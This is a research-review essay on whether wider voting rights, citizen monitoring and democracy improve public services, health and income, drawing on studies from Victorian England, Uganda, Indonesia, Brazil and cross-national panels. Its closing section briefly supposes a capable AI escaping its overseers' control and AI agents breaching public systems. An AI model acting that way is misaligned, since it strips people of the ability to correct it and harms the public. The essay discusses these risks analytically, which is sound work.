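Wider voting rights can also reduce spending on public health. In the filthy, overcrowded towns of Victorian England and Wales, elected borough councils paid for most sewers and clean water from the rates, a local tax on property. In principle, only people who paid the rates could vote.

In practice, the size of the electorate depended on local custom. Many tenants paid the rates through their landlords, and for years towns disagreed about whether these tenants could vote. In 1865, the share of men on the electoral roll ranged from 11% in one borough to 82% in another. Parliament gradually widened the franchise, and the average rose from 29% in 1852 to about 65% in 1884.

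*The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise* (Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, 2008) compares voting rights with spending on sanitation and similar services in about 75 boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. It finds that adding voters reduced spending where fewer than 40% of men could vote, and increased it above that level.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a town has one factory owner with property worth 60, three shopkeepers with 20 each and five labourers with 10 each. The total is 170, so a sewer costing 17 requires a tax of 10%. The owner would pay 6, each shopkeeper 2 and each labourer 1. The sewer is worth 10 to the owner, who needs healthy workers, but only 1.5 to each shopkeeper. It is worth 3 to each labourer, because the labourers live in the worst part of town.

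If only the owner votes, the town builds the sewer. If the shopkeepers can vote too, they defeat it by three to one. Once the labourers can vote as well, it passes by six to three. The shopkeepers oppose it because, although they are poorer than the owner, they would still pay more than they think the sewer is worth to them.

The historical pattern was similar. Small property owners, known as "economists" because they wanted to save money, often fought the wealthier "sanitarists", who favoured public works. In 1878 a witness complained to a parliamentary committee that the smaller voters did not use their power "upon very enlightened principles".

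The evidence covers only three years, and officials had some control over who got onto the electoral roll, so a council that disliked spending may have been able to shape its own electorate. The figures also measure spending, not deaths. But Jonathan Chapman's *Democratic reform and opposition to government expenditure* supports this finding, reporting that democratic reform in nineteenth-century Britain slowed the growth of towns' spending on public goods such as water supply. Chapman's explanation is that poor people may want less of this spending than richer people do, which suggests that the upturn Aidt and colleagues found above 40% was not universal.

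### When more spending helps

New voters have a reason to support a service when they value it more than their own share of the cost. Poor Brazilians relied on public clinics and would have gained little from the private doctors that richer people used. Black communities in the South received money that taxpayers across the state had helped provide. Small ratepayers in Victorian towns, by contrast, had to pay for sewers directly, and some of the benefits went to their neighbours.

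Cost is only part of the explanation. After American women gained the vote, the extra money for schools came mainly from local taxes, which their own households often had to pay. They seem to have cared enough about schools to accept this. Politicians also have to notice what the new voters want and expect them to vote accordingly. The Sheppard-Towner effect was short-lived, which suggests that the threat of a women's vote can influence politicians before they learn how women actually vote, but that this influence may not last.

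Even when spending rises, people may not be better off. Lagaras, Schneider and Tsoutsoura, in *Who Benefits from an Increase in Enfranchisement?*, compared workers in Brazilian municipalities on either side of the 40,500-voter cut-off. Where the machines arrived first, illiterate workers' earnings rose by about 7% relative to others, while those of highly skilled workers fell by almost 3%. Part of the gain came from government jobs. Temporary municipal employees increased by 157%, but there was no effect on permanent posts, which mayors have less freedom to hand out. Local governments also hired more public education staff, but school results did not improve.

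Lagaras and colleagues see this as a sign of patronage, with politicians giving people jobs in return for votes. The workers who got the jobs benefited, and a temporary job may be worth a great deal to an illiterate person. But their children's schools got more staff without getting better. The link to voting is also less direct than in Fujiwara's study, because the 1998 election did not choose mayors. Lagaras and colleagues suggest that when mayors brought in votes for members of Congress, the members rewarded them by sending federal money to their towns.

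A public service can also do less good than its supporters expect. In a Cato Institute research brief on American cities, researchers conclude that filtering and chlorinating water cannot explain why death rates fell between 1900 and 1940. They guess that better living conditions and nutrition were responsible. If they are right, counting waterworks would be a poor way to judge whether voters had made a city healthier.

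By the same reasoning, lower spending is not always a failure. A Victorian shopkeeper with little money to spare might reasonably have preferred to spend it on food and rent rather than a new sewer. But cholera and typhoid spread through whole towns, including to labourers who had no vote.

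## Monitoring and consultation without the power to remove anyone

Many reforms let people watch, question or advise officials without letting them dismiss or overrule anyone. For example, patients see a report card on their clinic, or villagers meet to review the accounts for a new road. These schemes are easier to introduce than wider voting rights, and donors have spent heavily on them. Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao of the World Bank estimated that the Bank put $85 billion into this approach in the early 2000s.

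For such a scheme to work through public pressure, five things have to happen in turn. People have to learn something, meet others who share their concern, and complain. The official then has to change course to avoid the consequences of ignoring them, and the change has to be large enough to improve people's lives. If each step happened half the time, independently of the others, all five would happen about once in 32 attempts.

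Researchers have tested many of these schemes in randomised trials, measuring whether people are more satisfied, whether officials or communities make different decisions, and whether outcomes such as health improve. A scheme can have any one of these effects without the others.

### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

*Power to the People* (2009), by Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson, reports the best-known success, which began at 50 rural clinics in Uganda in 2004. At half of the clinics, local organisations gave villagers and staff a report card on the clinic's performance. The two groups discussed it separately, then met and agreed on what each would do. The villagers gained no power to dismiss staff. A year later, deaths of children under five were about a third lower around these clinics than around the others. Villagers also monitored the clinics more closely, staff were absent less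 often, and more patients came, which seemed to support each step from closer monitoring to better health.

A larger trial ten years later did not reproduce the result. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a trial in 187 Ugandan health centres of a programme that copied the earlier one as closely as possible. After 20 months, the programme had not changed how closely people monitored the clinics, how often they used them or how many children died. The trial was large enough to rule out even small average effects on all three.

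Care improved a little. Clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs, and their patients were 2.3 points more likely to say that staff had explained the diagnosis clearly. Patients were also slightly more satisfied, but their health was no better.

The program did not get villagers to put any pressure on clinic staff. About 100 people came to the average community meeting, which Raffler and colleagues think should have been enough to start a campaign. But villagers could not easily tell whether a clinic was bad because its staff were lazy or because the government had sent too few drugs, and staff could always blame the government. Even villagers who knew the staff were at fault had no way to punish them.

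Staff may have improved because they felt watched by local government officials, who, unlike the villagers, could discipline them. The programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where these officials attended the meetings. However, the officials chose which meetings to attend, so they may have gone to places where staff were already more willing to improve.

Uganda had also become healthier since the first trial. Raffler and colleagues compared six similar trials, using death rates for the whole country or, in India, the state:

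| Trial and starting year | Deaths under five per 1,000 births at the start | More citizen pressure | More use of clinics | Better care | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No |
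| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Child deaths fell only in the two places where they had been most common. Raffler and colleagues write that the Indian trial reduced child deaths. This contradicts a table in the same paper, but a reduction in India would still fit the pattern. In Sierra Leone, deaths fell without any sign of more pressure on staff. More people went to the clinics, which can save many lives where sick children often get no professional care.

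Six trials are too few to establish this, since they differed in many ways besides death rates. The 2014 trial offers some support, because child deaths fell in the areas where they had been most common at the start. But Raffler and colleagues examined many subgroups, and some are likely to show an effect by chance.

The content of the report cards may matter too. Björkman, Svensson and a colleague later tested a cheaper version, which kept the meetings but gave villagers no data on their clinic's performance. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, lists 75 clinics across the earlier and later tests. The cheaper version had little effect on care or health. Villagers without the data mostly asked for more support from higher authorities, while those with it concentrated on problems that local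 staff could fix, such as absence and long waits.

### Wages and gravel in Java

Corruption is a good test of public monitoring, because villagers may see theft that a distant government misses. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared monitoring by villagers with government audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. Project officials had to account for their spending at a public meeting before they could collect the next instalment.

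After construction, engineers dug samples from each road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors checked local prices and asked villagers what the workers had earned. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. Some villages learned before building began that they would definitely be audited, which reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points. In other villages, researchers handed out hundreds of invitations to the public meetings, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and people at these meetings were more likely to discuss possible corruption.

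Only about 3% of meetings led to a serious response, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. The comment forms raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points, while invitations alone had no effect. Neither measure clearly reduced the total amount missing. Officials could usually ignore people's complaints with little consequence.

Wages were an exception. Invitations reduced the missing share of wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but made no difference to missing materials. Olken suggests this was because workers had more to gain from complaining about wages. Officials typically stole wages by persuading people to work for free, then billing the project as if they had paid them, so a worker who exposed this might get the money.

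Stolen gravel, by contrast, costs each villager very little. If officials took $500 worth from a village of 2,500 adults, each adult would lose 20 cents, which is hardly worth a quarrel with the village head. Unskilled wages were only about a fifth of the cost of a road, so recovering some of the stolen wages barely changed the total.

Local leaders could also weaken the consultation. The missing share fell by about 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed the comment forms, although some of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them, and the comments that came back were more favourable, probably because the heads had given the forms to people who supported the project.

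Audits had limits too. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly faulty paperwork that could not prove theft. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Officials may have replaced some of the theft with favours that the auditors did not check.

### Telling voters what politicians have done

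Voters can remove politicians, so information might be more useful to them than to patients or villagers. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined six trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The teams agreed on their methods in advance and promised to publish the results whatever they were.

In the two months before an election, the teams gave individual voters information about their politicians by leaflet, text message or video. In Brazil, for example, the information was about irregularities in municipal spending, and in Benin it was about how active members of the National Assembly had been. Most of the teams first asked voters what they believed. Learning that a politician was not unusually hard-working was bad news for voters who had thought otherwise, but good news for those who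 had expected even worse.

Voters had a lot to learn, since their beliefs about politicians had almost no relation to how those politicians had performed (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). But good news raised support for incumbents by only 0.6 percentage points, and bad news also raised it, by 0.4 points. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The 95% range for bad news runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5, so bad news might decide a close election, but it did not turn large numbers of voters against bad politicians.

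Here people had the power to punish, but what they learned did not change how they voted. This may be because the campaigns reached voters individually, so no one knew what their neighbours had learned. In Olken's trial in Java, the comment forms seem to have helped partly by showing villagers that others shared their complaints. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that Brazilian mayors were less likely to win re-election if auditors published evidence of corruption before the vote, especially in places with local radio. A radio report, like newspaper coverage of disaster relief, reaches many voters at once, and rival politicians can use it.

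### More satisfaction with similar projects

People may value a say even when it changes little. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, compared two ways of choosing development projects in 49 Indonesian villages. In some villages, a few representatives of each hamlet and various village leaders chose at a meeting, which was the normal method. In the others, all adults could vote, and about 80% did, roughly 20 times as many people as usually came to meetings.

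The share of people who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in villages that voted than in villages that held meetings. The share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher, and satisfaction with the whole programme was 13 points higher. Yet both groups of villages chose the same mix of roads, irrigation and water projects, though the locations differed somewhat. Olken found that people in the villages that voted were more satisfied even after accounting for differences in what their village had chosen.

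Each village also proposed a second project, which only women could choose. Voting moved these projects towards poorer hamlets, but also towards the types of project that village leaders preferred. Olken suggests this happened because both groups of villages drew up their lists of options at small hamlet meetings, which leaders may have dominated in poorer areas. Poor women could vote for a project near their homes, but they had less influence over which projects were on the list.

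Leaders could also bargain to get the result they wanted from a vote. One village head wanted a project for a hamlet whose support he needed at the next election. He persuaded people in another hamlet to vote for the project by promising to lobby the district government later for a road for their hamlet.

Villagers answered these questions before any project had been built, so the trial cannot show whether their lives improved. Greater satisfaction may still have practical value. Where everyone could vote, people were 17 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute labour, money or food to the project, although nobody checked whether they did. Satisfaction also matters to anyone who thinks having a say is valuable in itself. But an organisation that judges a consultation by how participants feel about it, as an AI company might, could count it as a success even if it changed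 no decisions.

### Committees and chiefs in Sierra Leone

Another hope is that people who practise making decisions together will gain influence that outlasts the scheme. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) tested this in 236 villages in Sierra Leone, where chiefs held much of the local power and women and young men had little say. The programme, GoBifo, gave each participating village $4,667, about $100 per household, for local projects. It also set up a village committee and required at least one of the three people who signed for the money to be a woman. An organiser spent about a day a week in each village, roughly six months in total over three and a half years.

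Little of the project's money went missing, and villages got better schools and latrines, more trade and more household possessions. Across 39 measures of the project's work, public facilities and economic welfare, the average gain was 0.30 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much villages normally differ). But across 155 measures of how villages made decisions and worked together, the average gain was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

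To see how people behaved without an organiser present, Casey and colleagues later offered every village building materials if it raised part of the cost itself. They also gave each village a tarpaulin and watched how people decided what to do with it. GoBifo villages were no better at raising money, and women there were no more likely to attend or speak at meetings.

Even if GoBifo had changed nothing about village politics, about eight of the 155 results would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Casey and colleagues wrote down their tests before seeing the final data, and they showed that without this plan they could have picked results to argue either that GoBifo had strengthened village institutions or that it had weakened them.

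The chiefs controlled the new committees as much as they controlled similar bodies in other villages. Women could speak at GoBifo's meetings because the programme required it, but chiefs had little reason to listen once the money and the organisers had gone. Casey and colleagues contrast this with India's reserved council seats, which gave women formal authority over public budgets.

A later study of the same villages, by the same three researchers and Maarten Voors, suggests that competence may sometimes matter more than participation. Villages competed for building grants by submitting proposals. Asking chiefs to delegate the task to skilled residents identified by a short test improved the proposals more than GoBifo's years of organising had.

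### Participatory budgeting in Brazil

Brazilian cities went further by letting residents help decide how to spend public money. Porto Alegre began participatory budgeting in 1989, under a mayor from the left-wing Workers' Party, and many other cities copied it. Residents met in their neighbourhoods each year to vote on priorities and elect delegates, who then worked with officials on the city's investment plans. The mayor and city council kept formal control of the budget but had publicly committed to following the residents' choices.

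In a 2014 study, Sónia Gonçalves compared Brazilian municipalities from 1990 to 2004. Those that adopted participatory budgeting raised the share of their budgets going to health and sanitation by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Their infant mortality also fell by about 1 to 2 more deaths per 1,000 births than it did elsewhere. If participatory budgeting caused both changes, it affected outcomes as well as decisions. A link between the spending and lower infant mortality is plausible, because clean water and sewers prevent the diarrhoeal diseases that kill many infants.

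But cities chose whether to adopt participatory budgeting, and Gonçalves's panel comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time. For example, a newly elected mayor who cared about poor neighbourhoods might have introduced participatory budgeting and improved the sewers, but might have improved the sewers without it too.

Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler, also writing in 2014, found that infant mortality was lowest in cities that had used participatory budgeting the longest. The benefits may build up over time, or cities may have kept the system where it was working and dropped it elsewhere. An earlier study of Brazil's larger cities, by Carew Boulding and Wampler, found slightly more spending on health and education but little evidence of better outcomes. The evidence that participatory budgeting changed spending is therefore stronger than the evidence that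 it saved lives.

### When officials have something to lose

In *Localizing Development* (2013), Mansuri and Rao reviewed about 500 studies of participation and decentralisation. They found that the people who took part tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours. Participation worked best when a capable central government supported it and monitored local officials, and encouraging people to organise was a poor substitute for such a government.

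The trials in Uganda and Java fit this conclusion. Buntaine and Daniels note in *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability* that citizens often know more about poor services because they experience them directly, while public institutions are better placed to punish the people responsible. A patient may know that the nurse is never there, but only the nurse's superiors can do anything about it. Citizen monitoring can therefore fail if complaints never reach anyone with the power to act on them.

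The Ugandan clinic trial of 2004 is the main exception. Villagers had no more formal power over staff then than in the larger trial of 2014, yet they appeared to achieve far more. Staff may have cared about their reputation among their neighbours, and high death rates left more room for easy improvements. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect, since the trial had only 50 clinics and its estimate was imprecise. The larger trial is probably a better guide to what similar schemes would do in most African countries today, because child mortality there is closer to Uganda's level in 2014 than in 2004.

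Elections can punish poor performance, at least where politicians might lose. Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch, cited by Raffler and colleagues, found that Ugandan politicians worked harder when voters received information on their performance, but only in competitive constituencies. Similarly, audits in the Java trial were most effective where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending went missing in those villages.

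## Democracy, health and growth across countries

Better schools in one state or healthier births in another do not necessarily make a whole country richer or healthier, because a government may fund one service by neglecting others. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, counts more than 1,100 studies since 2000 that compare countries to measure the effects of democracy. These studies examine income more often than any other outcome.

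### Income before and after democratisation

Between 1960 and 2010, democracies had about four times the average income of other countries, according to data in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019). *The influence of democracy on economic growth* (2026), a literature review from Stanford CDDRL, describes research that found wealth did not make countries democratic but made existing democracies much more likely to survive. This would make democracies richer on average even if democracy did nothing for growth.

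Acemoglu and colleagues looked at what happened within countries when they moved to or from democracy. Their panel covers 175 countries, with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. They count a country as democratic only if several sources agree that it is. Elections, limits on rulers and civil liberties usually improve together in a transition to democracy, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the vote.

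Income also tends to fall shortly before a country democratises, which can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose income in a dictatorship is usually 100, drops to 90 in a crisis that brings the dictator down, and would return to 100 under any government. Measured from the crisis year, democracy appears to raise income by 11%, even though it did not cause the recovery. Democracy appears harmful if its early years, when income is still low, are compared with the dictatorship's normal years.

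To avoid both errors, Acemoglu and colleagues take account of each country's income in the previous four years:

income = *b* × democracy + effect of past income + country effect + year effect + error

In effect, they compare a new democracy with countries that had been through a similar slump but stayed undemocratic. They estimate *b* at about 0.79, so democracy adds about 0.79% to income in its first year. It keeps adding that much every year, but about 3.7% of the accumulated gain also fades each year. The gain stops growing when the two balance:

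long-run gain = 0.79% ÷ 0.037 = about 21%

By this method, income is about 17% higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. The paper's other methods give 20-25%, so its summary figure is about 20%.

One of those methods uses regional waves of democratisation as an instrumental variable. A country is more likely to become democratic when neighbours with a similar political history have just done so, whatever its own economic prospects. Neighbours often share economic shocks too. Acemoglu and colleagues try to control for these shocks but cannot be sure they have accounted for all of them.

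### How long the gain lasts

The estimate of 21% depends heavily on how slowly the gain fades. In *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, Pesaran and Smith (2026) re-analysed the same data without assuming that countries would otherwise grow along parallel paths. They show that if countries' underlying trends differ, the standard method makes the gain seem to fade more slowly than it does, which exaggerates the long-run gain. They left out countries with too few years of data, but this barely changed the original result.

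| Estimate | First-year gain | Share that fades each year | Long-run gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 0.79% | 3.7% | 21% | 7% to 35% |
| Pesaran and Smith, different trends | 0.95% | 16.4% | 6% | -1% to 13% |
| Same, with different rates of fading | 1.29% | 21.8% | 6% | 0% to 12% |
| Same, only countries whose regime changed | 1.50% | 34.8% | 4% | -2% to 10% |

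The first-year gain is, if anything, larger in the re-analysis, but it fades much faster. However, if democracy raises income slowly over decades, allowing each country its own trend may wrongly count some of that gain as growth that would have happened anyway.

Other re-analyses reach different conclusions from Pesaran and Smith's. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) corrects for statistical biases in the original method and finds a long-run gain of about 25%, but it does not address different trends. *Democracy Doesn't Always Happen Overnight* allows for them and treats democratisation as a process with several stages. It concludes that studies treating democratisation as a single event substantially underestimate the gain.

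The effect may also have changed over time. Using five instrumental variables, *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) finds that democracy slowed growth between 2001 and 2020, probably by reducing investment and trade, but finds no such harm in the previous two decades. Agreement among the instruments strengthens the finding only if they do not share a flaw, a problem that also arose with Besley and Burgess's data on newspaper ownership.

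Doucette tested whether data on countries can show if democracy makes them richer. He randomly paired one country's political history with another's income history, which removed any real link between the two, then added an artificial benefit from democracy and checked whether the standard method found it. With data on about 180 countries going back to 1800, the benefit had to be about 16% of income for the method to detect it four times out of five. With 75 countries, it had to be 24%. If the true effect is small, statistically significant estimates are therefore likely to be much too large.

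Doucette analysed the real data in many reasonable ways and found that democracies were about 9% richer on average, with the middle half of the estimates between 5% and 13%. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also point to a modest benefit. *Does democracy cause growth* covers 188 studies and finds a positive effect about a third as strong as that of human capital (education and skills). Iwasaki (2026), in *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited*, combines 1,841 estimates from 98 studies published since 2000 and finds an average correlation of 0.02 to 0.03 after accounting for other influences. This correlation explains at most about a thousandth of the remaining variation in growth. But growth varies a lot from year to year, so a weak link could still add up over decades.

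A long-run gain of 5-10% therefore looks more plausible than 20%, and the evidence does not rule out zero. Some of any gain may also come from other countries treating democracies favourably. Park argues in *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth* that researchers have neglected this treatment. The benefit would be real, but it would not show that a country's voters had made its government work better.

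### Child deaths and missing autocracies

National income can rise without helping the poor, so child mortality is a better test of whether democracy helps them. In *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, Ross (2006) examined 44 countries that made a single, clear transition to democracy between 1970 and 1999. Their infant mortality fell by 10.7% in the five years before the transition and by 7.4% in the five years after it.

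Ross argues that earlier studies favoured democracy partly because they left out successful autocracies that published little data. Poor autocracies often had to publish statistics to get help from international lenders, while richer ones, such as Saudi Arabia and Libya, could withhold them. Ross compared 54 autocracies that had plenty of data with 26 that had little. Between 1970 and 2000, deaths of children under five fell from 206 to 125 per 1,000 births in the first group, and from 161 to 85 in the second.

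Ross used statistical estimates to fill in the missing figures, then compared all 168 countries with populations over 200,000 and found that democracy had little or no effect on child deaths. The estimates are an obvious weakness, but even without them, the link between democracy and child deaths disappeared once Ross accounted for fixed differences between countries and worldwide improvements in health.

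Democracies spend more on health and education, but Ross suggests that much of the money goes to people who would otherwise have paid for these services themselves. If a new public clinic mainly attracts families who used to see a private doctor, it lowers their bills but prevents few child deaths. In Brazil, by contrast, the extra health spending that followed electronic voting seems to have gone to services that poorer mothers relied on.

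Acemoglu and colleagues found that child mortality fell after democratisation, but the size of the fall is uncertain. They estimated a fall of about 25% after 25 years using one method and about 44% using another, and the second method failed a standard check on its instruments.

### Adult deaths that donors neglect

Democracy may make more difference to adult health, because foreign aid has done less to improve it. In *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (*The Lancet*, 2019), Bollyky, Templin and colleagues studied 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and stayed so. For each, they built a "synthetic control", a mix of 55 lasting autocracies weighted to resemble the country in income, education, child mortality and other respects. They used this mix to estimate what would have happened without democracy.

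Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15, leaving out the effects of HIV, was 3% higher than in the synthetic controls. For a 15-year-old who could expect to live another 55 years, that is about 20 extra months. But Bollyky and colleagues chose countries whose democracies had survived. If good economic or social conditions help a democracy survive, as the research on wealth suggests, those conditions could explain some of the health gain.

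Across 170 countries, changes in accumulated experience of democracy explained about 22% of the variation over time in deaths from heart disease and stroke, while changes in income explained 12%. Democracy explained very little of the variation in deaths from HIV and malaria. Donors spent $9.2 billion on HIV in 2017 but only $825 million on all non-communicable diseases, which include heart disease and cancer. An autocrat can therefore get money and praise from abroad for fighting HIV, but has less reason to treat high blood pressure unless people at home can demand it.

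Elections seem to matter to the link between democracy and health. When Bollyky and colleagues removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, its link with deaths from non-communicable diseases was no longer statistically significant. The link remained significant when they instead removed free expression or the breadth of the franchise. This fits the idea that rulers respond when they can lose office, but the parts of democracy overlap so much that the test cannot isolate the effect of elections. Diabetes is an exception, because donors neglect it too but democracy had no clear effect on it. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that obesity and people's failure to seek care may outweigh the effect of better services, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

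### Avoiding the worst policies

Democracy might also help by preventing disasters, even if it does little to improve ordinary policy. Suppose the rulers of two countries each propose five plans, which would change national income by +30%, +10%, 0%, -10% and -50%. Nobody can stop the first ruler, who carries out all five, for an average change of -4%. In the second country, courts and a legislature block the two most extreme plans, the best and the worst, so the average is 0%. If the worst plan had cut income by only 30%, both countries would have averaged 0%, and the second would only have had steadier results.

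The Great Leap Forward is the clearest example of a plan that should have been blocked. China's rapid growth in later decades is the usual example of what a government can achieve when nobody can block its plans. If the argument is right, results vary less among democracies, and a comparison of averages would miss much of this difference.

The raw figures that Acemoglu and colleagues report offer limited support for the idea that democracy prevents the worst results. Child mortality had a standard deviation of 48 deaths per 1,000 births in non-democracies and 33 in democracies. Primary-school enrolment also varied more in non-democracies, but secondary-school enrolment varied about equally in both. Democracies were richer to begin with, and that alone could have prevented many of the worst results.

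Limits on rulers may also encourage investment, since people are more willing to build a factory if the government cannot seize it. Pesaran and Smith found that countries with better protection against expropriation had higher incomes, even after accounting for how much capital they had. But an autocrat can also respect property, and rich countries can afford better courts, so the finding is not direct evidence that elections raise incomes.

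Dividing power without making anyone answer to the public can make governance worse. Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson argued that a secure autocrat has some interest in the whole economy because he takes a share of everything it produces. An autocrat who takes half of national income would reject a scheme that brought him 10 but destroyed 100 of other people's output, because he would lose 50 in revenue. A member of a divided elite who takes only 5% would accept the same scheme, because he would lose 5 and gain 10. Voters who depend on the same economy would have reason to stop him, but they could do so only if they had the power to remove him.

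In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) find a pattern that fits this argument. They classify about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 as democracies, autocracies or hybrid regimes, which combine features of both, such as contested elections with weak checks on the winner. They estimate that a permanent move from a hybrid regime to democracy raises long-run income by about 24%, and a permanent move from a hybrid regime to autocracy raises it by about 18%. The estimate for autocracy is less certain, because another of their methods gives 8%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

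Only seven of 433 regime changes went straight from autocracy to democracy, with no stage in between. Campos and colleagues find that countries leaving autocracy gained economically if they became full democracies within five years, and tended to lose if they did not. They acknowledge that grouping countries by what happened later may bias this comparison, since a growing economy could itself help a new democracy succeed.

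Partial reform may still be good for people's health. *Electoral Authoritarianism and Human Development*, by another Miller, finds that autocracies with multiparty elections have lower infant mortality and higher literacy than autocracies without them. Even an unfair election may give a ruler some reason to provide clinics and schools, though it may do little to protect investors.

### What the state can deliver

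A government that wants to help people also needs state capacity, meaning the ability to collect taxes, employ competent staff and carry out its decisions. Treating high blood pressure, for instance, takes trained staff to diagnose it, a steady supply of reliable drugs, and records of who needs them. If a democracy spends $30 per person on health but only 30% of it reaches patients as useful care, it delivers $9 of care per person, less than the $14 delivered by an autocracy that spends $20 and gets 70% of it to patients.

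Democratisation does not immediately create such a state. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal, which they counted as democracies in 2010, still struggled with corruption and weak administration. They also found that tax revenue tended to rise after democratisation, so democracy may build some of the capacity it needs. They found no sign that democracy harms growth in poor countries, and some evidence that it helps growth more where more people have been to secondary school.

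Some autocracies have greatly improved their people's health. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each raised life expectancy by ten years or more between 1996 and 2016. Foreign aid contributed heavily, but these governments still had to turn it into working health services. Cuba's life expectancy in 2016 was 3.5 years higher than its level of development would predict, down from 4.7 years higher in 1970. Ross doubts that false reporting explains the success of the autocracies missing from earlier studies, because international agencies check official figures against independent surveys.

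These cases show that a government can improve health without having to win fair elections. But autocracy is not a dependable way to improve health, because people living under a bad autocrat cannot vote for a better one. Niger and Mauritania were also autocracies, and both belong to the group in Ross's data where child mortality was higher and fell more slowly.

### Judging a single new case

Even a reliable average can be a poor guide to one country. *Where has democracy helped the poor* (2024) examined 61 democratic transitions separately. Democratisation reduced child deaths in 21 countries, increased them in eight and had no measurable effect in 32. Some of those 32 may have had effects too small to measure, but knowing only that a country is about to democratise is not enough to confidently expect fewer child deaths.

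Knowing more about a country is of limited help in predicting whether democracy will improve health there. According to *Where has democracy helped the poor*, most European transitions reduced child deaths. Those in Africa and Asia tended to help or make no difference, while those in Latin America tended to make no difference or do harm. Common theories about when democracy works do not explain this pattern. *Democracy Matters for Child Health* cites research suggesting that child mortality falls after transitions led by protest rather than violence. Such distinctions call for caution, because Doucette's simulations show that researchers using country-level data can rarely detect a difference between two groups of countries, even when democracy helps one far more than the other.

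The averages are most useful as a starting point, to be revised with evidence about whether voters in a particular case can remove the government in practice, whether anyone can block its worst decisions, and whether it can deliver what it promises. They are a much weaker guide to institutions unlike any in the data, such as a public vote on how a company uses advanced AI, and they can't show whether the company would have to obey the result.

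## Whether exposure and elections would catch harms from AI

Publicity and elections can prevent famine when starving people are visible, voters can blame the government for slow relief, the government needs their votes, officials know the remedy, and they have time to use it, usually weeks or months after a failed harvest. Bengal's famine in 1943 and India's chronic hunger each lacked at least one of these conditions.

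The table compares famine with four harms from AI. Loss of control here means that a very capable AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop or correct it.

| Harm | Visible? | Traceable to a government? | Falls on voters? | Known remedy? | Time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Yes, if reporters can get there | Usually, through slow relief | Yes, unless the victims lack votes | Yes, food or paid work | Weeks or months |
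| Higher power bills | Yes, every month | Largely, since public bodies approve data centres and many power prices | Yes | Yes, charge data centres for the costs they cause | Years |
| Harm to children from chatbots | In single cases, but the total is hard to count | Partly, through weak rules | Yes, as parents | Partly | Enough for most children, too late for some |
| AI agent breaching a public system | Only if someone detects it and reports it | Partly, but the developer may be abroad | Often only indirectly | Partly, by fixing the flaw and restricting the agent | Often none before the breach |
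| Loss of control | Perhaps only when it is too late | Weakly, before it happens | Yes, along with everyone else | No proven one | Possibly none |

Rising power bills are the harm from AI most like famine. Birnbaum and Allison report in *Data centres to deepfakes* that American voters increasingly blame AI for electricity bills that have risen by as much as 267%. The typical rise is smaller, and fuel prices and ageing grids also push bills up. But the remedy is fairly clear, and politicians had begun to pursue it before the November 2026 elections. According to Mondaq's *TMT Companies Should Prepare For Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), the White House announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, which some Democrats called toothless, and a Republican-led House committee advanced a bill to make large power users pay for the infrastructure they need.

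Harm to children is harder to see, because their conversations with chatbots are private and their distress can have many causes. Voters would therefore struggle to judge a government by the overall trend, as they do with child nutrition in Mani and Mukand's model. A single case can still alarm many parents. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists children's online safety among the measures most likely to pass under a divided US government.

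### Data centres in the US midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that AI was a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, power bills and children's use of chatbots. But Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

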